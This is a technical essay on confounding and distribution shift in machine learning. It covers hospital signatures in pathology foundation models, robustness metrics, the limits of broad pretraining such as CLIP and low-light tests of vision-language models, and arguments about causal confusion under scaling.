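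This is probably because the words of a review are much better evidence than the tag. A careful reader can tell from the words alone whether the writer was pleased, so when X is the full text, P(Y|X) hardly depends on the tag and hardly changes when the tag's correlation with Y does. A model that has not yet learned to use the words this well relies on the tag, but more examples can teach it to use the words. In the hospital example, the mark is the only input, so the model has no better evidence to learn from.

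The same reasoning applies to the paper's main demonstration, in which the tags imitate the names of the two websites. The F1 score of the fully fine-tuned model fell from 91.4 to 37.8 when the share of tags matching the label fell from 90% to 10%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and with balanced classes like these it is close to accuracy. If we treat it as accuracy, the model was right on about 98% of reviews with matching tags and only 31% of the rest. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder, whose score fell from 87.8 to 15.3, was right on about 97% and 6%, which means it relied on little more than the tag. Direct transfer failed badly in both cases, but some of the loss comes from what the models had failed to learn about the text, since a model that judged the text perfectly would have lost almost nothing.

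### Is the first factor really stable?

According to step 2, the label depends on the input and the hidden variable in the same way everywhere. Mao and colleagues justify this for photographs by assuming that the labelling process and the underlying concepts do not change. That is reasonable for birds, since someone who labels a duck on a lake as a waterbird will presumably give a duck on a lawn the same label.

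In medicine, the label for a given condition can change over time. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose official definition moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. A patient with the same condition and the same records could receive a different label before and after the change. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and doctors recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The biology can change too. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* mentions patients who develop resistance to a drug, so that the same dose no longer has the same effect. The provenance shift that Tan and colleagues simulate also violates step 2.

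Expanding U to include the definition of sepsis in force at the time would make P(y|x,u) stable by construction, so the assumption would hold. But the target would then have a value of U that never occurred in the source. The source contains no information about P(y|x,u) for that value, so the assumption would not help predict y in the target.

No one can check step 2 from inputs and labels alone, as Reddy and colleagues point out. If the hospitals kept their scanners but exchanged patients, the disease rate would be 20% in specialist centres and 80% in general hospitals, and step 2 would be false. Yet half the scans would have the mark, half the patients would have the disease, and 26% of marked scans would show disease, as in Case B, so the two situations produce the same distribution of X and Y.

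They call for opposite responses, though. Suppose the developer finds out which hospital each scan came from and predicts disease for every patient in a specialist centre, as the source data suggest. This rule is right 80% of the time in Case B, but 20% of the time if the hospitals have exchanged patients. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that a change in P(Y|X,U) can impair a model even when the confounder is known.

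The original rule still usually fails if both factors change, because P(Y|X) changes too unless the two changes happen to offset each other. When step 2 fails, any remedy that estimates P(y|x,u) in the source and carries it over to the target also becomes unreliable.

### When the input reveals the hidden variable

A more serious objection is that step 3 fails if the type of hospital can be identified with certainty from the input. The hospital example has a single mark, but a real scan has millions of pixels, which may be enough to identify the type. P(u|x) is then 1 for the right type and 0 for the other, however rare either type becomes, and P(Y|X) equals P(Y|X,U) at the true value of U. If step 2 holds, a change in the hidden variable's frequency then does no harm.

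Five marks are enough to show the effect. If each appears independently on 90% of specialist scans and 10% of general ones, the odds that a scan with all five comes from a specialist centre are 59,049 to 1 in the source and 6,561 to 1 in Case A. Its chance of disease is 80% in both, to within 0.01 percentage points.

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a formal basis. Its proposition states that if every feature of the input adds at least some fixed amount of information about U beyond what the earlier features gave, then as the number of features grows, the most revealing inputs can make us arbitrarily close to certain about U.

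The proof is by contradiction. If there were a ceiling, the ratio between an input's probability under one value of U and its probability under the other would also be bounded, and so would the average of the ratio's logarithm. But that average is the sum of the information from each feature, which grows without bound as features are added.

The proposition is about the most revealing inputs, so it does not establish that every input reveals U. With five marks, about 8% of scans have two or three marks, and their origin is as uncertain as it was with a single mark. For a scan with three, the chance of disease still falls from 74% to 50% in Case A. This ambiguous share shrinks as more marks are added if the marks are independent, but real features overlap. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, and a customer's private reason for buying something may not show in the review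 at all. Prashant and colleagues need only a few revealing inputs, which they use to work out what the values of U are and then correct the predictions for the ambiguous inputs.

Good evidence supports the objection as a description of hospitals, though. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from four public datasets, treating each dataset as a hospital. The networks' representations often separated hospitals perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied no training data. Reddy and colleagues also support the objection by proving that, in a setting where environments differ in P(U), adding recorded variables that carry information about U makes P(Y|X) change less between environments.

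A network that can recognise which hospital a scan came from may become less accurate for some patients. For each of nine disease labels, Compton and colleagues compared a network trained on one hospital with a network trained on that hospital and a second one, testing both networks on both hospitals. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose disease status could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the rest, which suggests that the networks were using the hospital as a clue. The test scans came from the same hospitals as the training scans, so this was not a failure of transfer. But it shows that a network that can recognise the hospital uses the local disease rate, which works on average as long as that rate stays the same. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one dataset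 and 1.3% of those in another, and either figure could change with the season.

The objection also assumes that the encoder has kept the information that identifies U. Federici and colleagues show that dropping information can reduce or increase the change in P(Y|X). In their example, the input has two parts. The distribution of Y given only the first part is the same in source and target, but given only the second part, it changes at least as much as it does given both. The size of the change therefore depends more on which information the encoder dropped than on how much it dropped.

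More fundamentally, the objection covers only changes in how common each value of the hidden variable is. If the variable's influence on the input changes, a rule learned from a more revealing input fails more badly. Suppose the hospitals exchange scanners, as in Case B, and each scanner leaves its five characteristic marks. A rule that follows the majority of the marks falls from 79.5% accuracy in the source to 20.5% in the target, whereas a rule based on a single mark falls only from 74% to 26%. An encoder that ignored the marks would leave only the overall disease rate to predict from, which is 50% in both source and target. In Case A, the same encoder would mislead the model because the overall rate drops to 26%, while a model that could identify every hospital would still give the right probabilities. A developer who doesn't know which change will occur therefore cannot know whether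 to keep or remove the traces of the hospital.

The link from hospital to scan routinely changes. Besides differences in equipment, Butler and colleagues mention software updates, which can alter the performance of a medical imaging system. A hospital in the target can also be entirely new, a case Prashant and colleagues rule out by assuming that every value of U in the target also occurred in the source. A network may well be able to detect that a scan comes from an unfamiliar hospital, as those of Compton and colleagues could, but this does not reveal how common the disease is there.

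Confounding can therefore be harmless, but stable links from the confounder to the input and to the label are enough only if the confounder is also as common in the target as in the source, or if it can be identified from the input. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that a model can safely rely on a confounded association if both links are stable natural mechanisms, and suggests that a model built on such biological links should transfer to other demographic groups. In Case A, however, both links are perfectly stable and the probabilities are still wrong. Unknown confounders do not always prevent transfer either. If a scan identifies its hospital beyond doubt, it will support the right prediction whatever the mix of hospitals, provided the scanners and the local disease rates stay the same. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* therefore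 overstates the problem when it calls generalisation to a new distribution "fundamentally infeasible" in the presence of unknown confounders.

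## Hospital signatures in pathology models: a measured case

The scanner marks in the hospital example were imaginary, but images of pathology slides have real ones. To look for cancer, a laboratory freezes a piece of tissue or fixes it in formalin, cuts it into thin sections, and colours them with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin. A scanner then turns each glass slide into a digital image. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain how these steps mark the image in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. Freezing and formalin leave different artefacts, the colour depends on the dye recipe and how long the tissue stays in the dyes, and scanners differ in calibration and magnification. Hospitals also treat different patients, so some differences between their slides are biological.

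### How the hospital gets into the features

A pathology foundation model is an encoder that developers pretrain on such images for use in many later tasks. They cut the slides into small square tiles and train the encoder on them without diagnoses. UNI, for example, learned from over 100 million tiles from 100,426 slides, according to the survey *A new era in computational pathology*. Like many of these models, it learned by a version of the scheme in which an encoder has to give matching representations to altered copies of an image. The copies come from the same tile, so they share a slide, dye batch and scanner. Unless the alterations hide the traces that these leave in the image, the encoder can use them to match the copies, and nothing in the training discourages this. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, similarly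 explain that training without labels rewards an encoder for capturing any structure that recurs in the images, including technical artefacts.

The hospital is easy to predict from the features. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, trained linear probes on nine frozen encoders to predict where a tile came from. On lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals, the probes were almost always right. On lung-cancer slides from five contributors to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour slides, accuracy exceeded 90% for most encoders. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, repeated the test with seven pathology encoders, most of them newer, and found accuracies of at least 99.8% on the Dutch slides. An encoder trained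 only on everyday photographs reached 99.7%, so a model can encode the signature without being trained on tissue images.

The probes still identified the Dutch hospital more than 97% of the time for most encoders after Kömen and colleagues applied stain normalisation. This standard correction shifts the colours of every image towards a common reference, and colour is the most obvious possible source of the hospital signature.

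### From the hospital signal to wrong diagnoses

A hospital signal does no harm to a classifier if the hospital is unrelated to the diagnosis, so Kömen and colleagues varied how strongly the two were related. They trained linear probes to tell tumour tiles from normal ones, using 30,000 tiles from the two Dutch hospitals. In the balanced version, each hospital supplied half of the tumour tiles and half of the normal ones. In the other versions, the first hospital supplied 67%, 83% or 100% of the tumour tiles, and the second supplied the same share of the normal ones. The test tiles always reversed the 100% version, with every tumour tile from the second hospital and every normal tile from the first.

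Accuracy was above 90% with balanced training but fell below 50%, worse than guessing, with training at 100%. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that AUC dropped to nearly zero, so the classifiers ranked almost every tumour tile below almost every normal one.

The 100% version is an extreme case, because "comes from the first hospital" and "contains tumour" fit the training labels equally well. Nothing in the data distinguished the rule the developer wanted from the other, so the result shows only which one the probe learned. The 83% version is closer to what a developer might collect. A rule based on the hospital alone is right for 83% of its training tiles, and the balanced experiment shows that the features support a better rule. Accuracy on the reversed test still dropped significantly. As with the website tags, the information needed for a good prediction was available,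 but the classifier had learned to rely on something else.

A likely reason is that the hospital signal lies in the features' high-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues showed that a linear probe favours these directions, and assumed that spurious features often lie there. Kömen and colleagues reduced the features of the lung-cancer tiles to the ten directions of greatest variance, and for UNI and another model, Phikon, these identified the contributor almost as well as the full features did. However, the hospital was generally easier to identify from the more recent encoders' features, yet those encoders lost slightly less accuracy at 67% and 83%. Kömen and colleagues leave the reason open.

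Stain normalisation raised accuracy in the unbalanced versions, but accuracy at 100% remained below chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the hospital, but it generally made predictions for a new hospital worse. Using text descriptions of the images worked better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose multimodal model, described groups of similar tiles under instructions to mention only biology, and a text encoder turned the descriptions into features. On the Dutch slides, classifiers using these features lost no accuracy even when the link was fully reversed. On lung slides they lost some accuracy, but they were the only classifiers to keep an AUC above 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues also asked for descriptions of the staining, the features revealed the hospital much more clearly.

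### Three measures of robustness

Because almost every encoder reveals the hospital, researchers have looked for a measure of how strongly it competes with the biology. One of the earliest comes from de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found each tile's 50 nearest neighbours in the features of ten models. Their robustness index, with the neighbours of all tiles added together, is

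R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

A neighbour that matches on both cancer type and centre counts in both the numerator and the denominator of the index. In this dataset, neighbours picked at random would give an index of 1. A model that grouped the tiles perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score about 4, and one that did the opposite would score about 0.25. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Linear classifiers trained on the features predicted the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

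De Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each tile the most common label among its neighbours. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, one in five of the neighbours that caused a mistake should come from the tile's own centre by chance. With the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The model represented tiles from the same centre so similarly that the shared centre outweighed the cancer type.

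PathoROB is a larger benchmark from many of the same researchers, and appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, it compares 20 models on balanced data from several centres. The data cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes. PathoROB's index ignores neighbours that match on both counts or on neither:

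RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but another centre, and OS the number with another class but the same centre. It runs from 0 to 1, and above 0.5 the biology dominates.

Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, summarise an earlier version of the PathoROB study. The 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on the robustness index, and those trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Accuracy remained lower across centres even after stain normalisation combined with batch correction, which statistically evens out differences between centres in the finished features. Fine-tuning on matched scans of the same tissue looks more promising, since it raised the index of all seven models in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

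Grisi and colleagues point out that PathoROB's index leaves out any tile with no neighbours of either informative kind within the chosen number. On its lymph-node data, only 10% to 46% of the tiles counted, depending on the model. Their alternative, CRoMa, gives every tile a score:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other centres, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of other classes from the same centre. The margin is positive when biological class affects these distances more than the centre does. A margin of 0.20 means that d_OS is 1.5 times d_SO.

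The table below covers six of the models that appear in both de Jong et al. and Grisi et al. Grisi et al. also recalculated PathoROB's index. The last three columns are for lymph-node tiles.

| Model | R, five cancer types (neutral: 1) | RI (neutral: 0.5) | Median margin (neutral: 0) | Tiles with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 22.1% |
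| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2% |

The measures rank these models in much the same order but disagree about which ones pass. Virchow and UNI2-h score below the neutral value in the first column and above it in the next two. The columns differ in tissue as well as formula, and tissue has a large effect. Across the 20 models that Grisi and colleagues tested, median margins ran from −0.44 to 0.20 on lymph nodes but from 0.11 to 0.58 on oesophageal tissue, so a score means little without the name of the dataset. Even where the median was positive, the worst tenth of the tiles had a negative average margin, and this held for all 20 models on every tile dataset.

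In the lymph-node results, models trained on more data did not always have higher margins. Hibou-L, trained on over a million slides, had the lowest median margin, while CONCH, which used about 21,400 slides and learned from captions as well as images, tied for the highest. The control model, trained on everyday photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was worse at recognising tumours than any of them.

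Grisi and colleagues tested whether the margin predicts actual failures by training linear probes on data with an increasingly strong link between centre and class. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on balanced test data from the training centres, and 0.64 to 0.85 on data from new centres, where other differences also matter. But PathoROB's index did about as well on the training centres, with 0.86 to 0.92. On the lymph-node data, even ranking the models by how accurately a simple classifier could identify the centre gave almost the same order. The margin's main advantage is that it can identify the vulnerable tiles, which a single score per model cannot do.

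### Why a benchmark can hide the fault

All of these tests deliberately separate the hospital from the biology, which ordinary benchmarks usually don't do. The Cancer Genome Atlas is the best-documented example. Each sample carries a code for its source site. Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) explain in *Biased data, biased AI* that each code belongs to one institution and one cancer type, so the code alone identifies the cancer type.

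A model receives only the image, not the code, and an institution can have several codes, so recognising the institution does not always determine the diagnosis. But 57 of the 141 institutions supplied only one type of cancer. Most of these were small contributors. Of the 24 institutions that supplied about three-quarters of the slides, only one had a single cancer type. The larger institutions still supplied the cancers in very different proportions, so recognising the institution helps predict the diagnosis for their slides too.

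Dehkharghanian and colleagues found signs that a model had learned hospital signatures. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained on everyday photographs and the other trained to classify cancers in The Cancer Genome Atlas. A small classifier identified which of the larger institutions an image came from with 70% accuracy using the first network's features and 86% using the second's, although neither network was trained to recognise institutions. The second network's features also gave higher accuracy within each cancer type, so its knowledge of cancer types cannot explain the whole difference.

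If a developer holds back a random sample of slides for testing, the same institutions appear in the training and test sets, so a classifier that relies on the institution scores well on both. The test score is accurate for the source, as the crude rule's score was on the held-back reviews, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would do at a hospital where the link is different.

Howard and colleagues measured how much this inflates results. They trained networks to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic characteristics from the Atlas's slides, first splitting the slides at random and then keeping each institution's slides on one side of the split. Separating the institutions lowered AUC by 0.069 on average. The networks could predict 56 of the characteristics under the random split, but could no longer predict 20 of those once the institutions were separated. For breast cancer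 patients, the AUC for predicting genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is almost chance.

The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients were mostly of African ancestry. Networks trained under the ordinary split more often misclassified tiles from its patients of European ancestry as African, as one would expect if they were detecting the hospital, though the comparison included only three patients of European ancestry. Accuracy declined little for characteristics that a pathologist can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade, which fits the earlier point that a confounder has less influence when the input contains strong evidence.

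The average loss of 0.069 is a better guide to ordinary practice than the collapse in the reversed experiments, where the researchers made the link as misleading as possible. The average loss could also have other causes, such as different patients or unfamiliar equipment at a new institution.

### What the hospital label leaves out

Researchers could measure these effects because the slides were labelled by hospital. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin cannot detect a confounder that nobody has labelled. The hospital label stands in for several causes that are mostly unrecorded, including the dyes, the tissue preparation and the patients. Kömen and colleagues did not establish how much each cause contributes, and they note that some of the signature may reflect real biological differences that a model should represent.

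Other work has only begun to separate the causes. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluations rarely trace a change in performance to a specific, measurable property of the stain. Howard and colleagues tried to isolate staining by adding an artificial stain to some slides from a single hospital. A network could pick out the altered slides perfectly, and its AUC was still 0.934 after the slides were converted to greyscale. This proves that a stain can be enough to produce a signature, but not that staining is a major part of real signatures, as they suggest. In controlled experiments on soft-tissue tumours, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that several foundation models were robust to changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with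 varied staining.

Individual slides also have signatures. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from the same Dutch hospital. A nearest-neighbour classifier graded the tissue with 72% to 80% accuracy when its training tiles came from the same slide, but with only 47% to 60% on a slide it had not seen. The models' features identified the slide 81% to 90% of the time, against 11% by chance. The sample is small, and real differences between patients' tumours may explain part of the gap in grading accuracy. But because every slide came from one hospital, balancing the data between hospitals would not have closed it.

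## How far broader pretraining helps

The pathology encoders learned only from slides, so an obvious response to their failures is to pretrain on much broader data. Billions of web images include night photographs, drawings, paintings and pictures from every kind of camera. If a corpus contains every style and lighting condition a model could meet later, it seems to be missing nothing important.

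Variety should also help by breaking correlations. If some cows in the corpus stand on beaches, an encoder can't rely on grass to identify cows and has to learn what they look like. Training on many conditions should make an encoder better at distinguishing them as well, which helps because a hidden variable that the input fully reveals does no harm when only its frequency changes. Some evidence supports this optimism. Pathology models trained on more data tended to score higher on PathoROB, and CLIP was unusually accurate on sketches and paintings. Many researchers took CLIP's scores as a sign that it generalises beyond its training data, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) set out to test that view.

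### What fine-tuning keeps from pretraining

Fine-tuning overwrites part of what a model learned in pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues work out which part for logistic regression, a model with one weight per feature, in which the weighted sum wᵀx determines the probability of each label. With labels y of +1 and −1, training minimises

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx))

over the fine-tuning examples. They assume that this loss has a minimum, which excludes data that a linear rule separates perfectly. They also assume that the inputs lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the whole feature space, so that some directions never vary. In a set of daytime photographs, for example, a feature that responds only to darkness would always be zero.

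Their theorem is that gradient descent from initial weights w₀, with a suitable step size, ends at

ŵ = w* + proj(w₀),

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data and proj(w₀) is the part of the initial weights at right angles to W. As with the yellow square of Salman and colleagues, training changes the weights only along directions present in the fine-tuning data, so it can move them only within W. There the loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any start. Outside W, the weights keep their initial values.

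In the hospital example, the fine-tuning set contained scans with and without the scanner mark, so no direction was unused. After fine-tuning, the model gives marked scans a 74% chance of disease whatever its initial weights, even if it was pretrained on data from every hospital in the world, and it is as wrong as before if the hospitals swap scanners. By contrast, when all the fine-tuning photographs are from daytime, the weight on darkness keeps its value from pretraining. A model that learned to ignore darkness will go on ignoring it, while a model with random initial weights may react arbitrarily to its first night-time photograph. Pretraining can also do harm in the unused directions, as it did with the yellow square.

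The theorem covers linear models with fixed features, trained until the loss stops falling. In a deep network, pretraining also determines which features are available, and fine-tuning sets are often too small to determine every weight. A better encoder might therefore reduce a model's reliance on a spurious tag, much as extra training examples did in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, though experiments would have to show by how much.

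### The ImageNet experiments

Comparing accuracy on the target would not answer it, because a model that is better at everything is usually better there too. For many shifts, models trained from scratch fall close to a straight line when their target accuracy is plotted against their source accuracy, once both are put on a suitable scale. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats this line:

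effective robustness = target accuracy − target accuracy predicted from source accuracy.

Suppose that models trained from scratch typically reach 60% accuracy on the target when their source accuracy is 80%, and 74% when it is 90%. A pretrained model with 80% source accuracy and 67% target accuracy then has an effective robustness of 7 percentage points. Another pretrained model with 90% source accuracy and 74% target accuracy has no effective robustness, even though it is more accurate than the first on both the source and the target.

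Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create four shifts. The two in-support shifts were a colour tint that matched the label in the source but not in the target, and a change in class frequencies. The two out-of-support shifts were random tints and upside-down images, which occurred only in the target. The team trained one image model from scratch to set the baseline for effective robustness, then fine-tuned two pretrained models of the same design, one of them CLIP, in three ways. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to the random tints and upside-down images, but almost none to the misleading tint or the changed class frequencies. Making the bias in the source weaker or stronger did not alter this.

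They also compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that other developers had pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest of these 55 had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 points. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of sketches of the same classes, some had far higher effective robustness.

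ImageNet-V2 is weaker evidence about bias than the tint experiment. Pretraining helped more with out-of-support than in-support images among sketches and artistic renditions, but on ImageNet-V2 it helped with neither group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 may contain harder examples. If so, there was no misleading correlation for pretraining to correct.

A clearer natural case is a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model can use sex to predict hair colour in this collection, but it will then do badly on blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on the whole collection had little effective robustness on its worst-performing group, whereas fine-tuning on only 64 images edited to break the link between sex and hair colour gave much better results.

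The resulting rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with new kinds of input but not with biased data. Results on satellite images suggest that these two problems are separate. The target images were several years newer than the source images, and the source had few images from some regions of the world. Pretraining helped, and so did retraining only the final layer on data balanced between groups. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and combining them worked best.

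This rule is about the gap between source and target, so a developer who cares only about target accuracy may still gain a lot from a better pretrained model, as the one with 90% and 74% illustrates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also discuss an exception to the rule. Earlier work by Tu and others found that pretrained language models were sometimes more robust to spurious correlations because they generalised better from the few training examples that contradicted those correlations. This requires the training data to include such examples and the input to contain the real evidence.

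### CLIP without drawings

Sketches were new to models trained on ImageNet, but two billion images from the web probably include them. The gains on ImageNet Sketch could therefore come from true generalisation or from sketches in the pretraining data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated these explanations by retraining CLIP on a web collection with drawings, paintings and other renditions removed.

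They began with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million. They then hand-labelled 19,000 of these, along with 12,000 images from standard test sets, by texture. Images with fine surface detail counted as natural, those with flat or simplified textures as renditions, and those with a mixture of the two as ambiguous. They used the labels to train classifiers to sort the rest, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into each category belonged there. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left out nearly two-thirds of the deduplicated images as ambiguous. About a million of the "natural" images may therefore be misclassified, so the experiment may slightly understate the effect of removing renditions.

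Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained the same CLIP model from scratch on four datasets of 57 million images each. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned versions.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
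| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Even the model trained on the random sample, which contained an estimated 4.5 to 8 million clear renditions and many ambiguous images, did about as well. CLIP's ability to recognise drawings therefore came largely from drawings in its training data. Before the rendition tests were cleaned, the model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on them because some of the test images were photographs.

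An earlier study by some of the same researchers had seemed to show the opposite, because CLIP still did well after they removed training images that closely resembled test images. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the training data still included that style.

The models did generalise to some extent. An accuracy of 17.8% is well above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, and models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Coverage alone also struggles to explain the results on upside-down images in the ImageNet experiments, since such images are presumably uncommon on the web. Still, the two sets of experiments fit together well if "new" means new to the fine-tuning set. Pretraining helps with a style missing from that set mainly when the pretraining corpus contained it.

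These are small models by current standards. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger datasets because the relative loss hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. That seems reasonable for a style that is entirely absent from the training data, but a much larger corpus is less likely to lack any given common style. The more worrying omissions are things that seldom appear on the web, such as images from a particular hospital's new scanner.

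### Lighting and current models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, still struggle with dark images, even though such images are not rare on the web. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha et al., 2025) tested several of these models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and the older GPT-4o, on about 9,400 multiple-choice questions about indoor scenes. Each image was darkened in five steps, from a quarter of the original light to 1/512 of it, with simulated sensor noise of the kind cameras add in low light. Accuracy fell for every model. At the two darkest levels it was often 30% to 35%, while guessing would give 33%. At the darkest level, some models did worse than GPT-4 did from the question alone. One model answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions, although black was correct for only 15%.

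Much of this is lost information, which no amount of pretraining can restore. In a separate test with open-ended questions, reducing the light to about 1/180 lowered GPT-4o's score from 75.0% to 66.8% and the human score from 85.1% to 50.7%. Software that brightens images raised accuracy at the darkest levels but reduced it at the moderate ones.

Broad pretraining has also left the encoders of two Qwen models sensitive to changes in brightness, even when the content of the image stays the same. *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming* (2026) compares the encoders' features before and after such a change. It reports that their similarity, which is 1 for identical features, falls from about 0.98 after a slight change to roughly 0.65 after an extreme one.

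Newer tests show similar results. In *SynDORBench* (2026), many models scored well above 0.8 F1 by day, but none reached 0.8 at night. Smaller models in the Gemma 3 family tended to do better than larger ones, though some mid-sized models had an advantage at night. *VLAN* (2026), a test of navigation for people with different accessibility needs, also found lower success at dusk and in poor visibility. InternVL3.5 was the most consistent across conditions.

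Whether a stronger encoder counts as more robust can depend on whether one measures its success rate under changed conditions or how far that rate falls. In a robot-navigation experiment in *LCLA* (2026), replacing CLIP's encoder with the stronger SigLIP raised the success rate in an unfamiliar room from 62.5% to 77.1%. In very low light, the change raised the rate from 53.8% to 64.6%. The paper describes SigLIP as more robust, and it did perform better in the dark, but its success rate fell by 12.5 points, compared with 8.7 for CLIP.

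*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that several robot models lost only about 10 points when the lighting changed, and it attributes much of this robustness to cameras on the robot's wrist. The same models often failed when someone moved the target object, apparently because they had memorised its usual position. This is close to what the rule of thumb predicts, since the models tolerated a change in appearance but relied on a regularity in their training data.

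Lighting is a nuisance factor in all these tests, because it does not change the correct answer to a question about a sofa. The tests therefore address the claim that a broad corpus covers every condition, but they do not show what happens when a hidden variable also influences the label.

### Does causal confusion survive scaling?

Kirk and Krueger (2022) argue in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, that even complete coverage may not be enough. A model is causally confused if it has learned the wrong account of what causes what. The term comes from research on systems that learn by copying an expert. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed that giving such a system more information can make it perform worse. For example, a car that copies human drivers may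 learn to brake when its own brake light is on, because the two usually go together.

In the post's example, X is whether a person wears shorts, Y is whether they buy ice cream, and the unrecorded U is whether the sun is shining. A person in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time in the sun and 25% of the time otherwise, so

P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.9 × P(sun|shorts) + 0.25 × P(no sun|shorts).

(The post weights the two terms by how common sunshine is overall. The correct weights are its frequency among people in shorts, but the argument is the same.)

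Suppose 90% of people wearing shorts are in the sun in one town and 10% in another, and the correct probabilities of the outcome being predicted are therefore 83.5% and 31.5%. A model trained on equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns, with no record of the town or the weather, learns 57.5%. This is wrong in both towns, even though both were in the training data, and more data in the same proportions would not help. The developer would have to match the mix of weather in the training data to that of the target town, or tell the model which town each example came from.

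The second half of the argument concerns using models to make decisions. Someone who relies on the correlation between shorts and ice cream sales might hand out shorts to sell more ice cream, which would do nothing for sales. The decision depends on P(Y|do(x)), the distribution of Y when x is set by intervention, and a fixed dataset of observations may not determine it. Kirk and Krueger give a related example from language models. The people who wrote the training text often knew things that the text does not state. A model that makes an error early in an answer may continue as though a well-informed writer had written the error, and so make more errors.

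They thought this problem was likely to prevent scaled-up models from reasoning with human concepts, but less likely to prevent them from being highly competent. Their conclusion that ordinary training "can never" avoid causal confusion without labels for the source of each example is too strong, because the model can infer the weather if the text mentions sunglasses, a heatwave or the name of the town.

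One commenter on the post argued that a neural network can discover a hidden variable by noticing that shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together. Kirk and Krueger answered that the network could not know which hidden variables were right without interventions or source labels. Another commenter suggested that although text from Reddit may often lack a label, some of it names the site, and a model could learn from those examples to estimate where the rest came from. Like the method of Prashant and colleagues, this fails if no input reveals the hidden variable.

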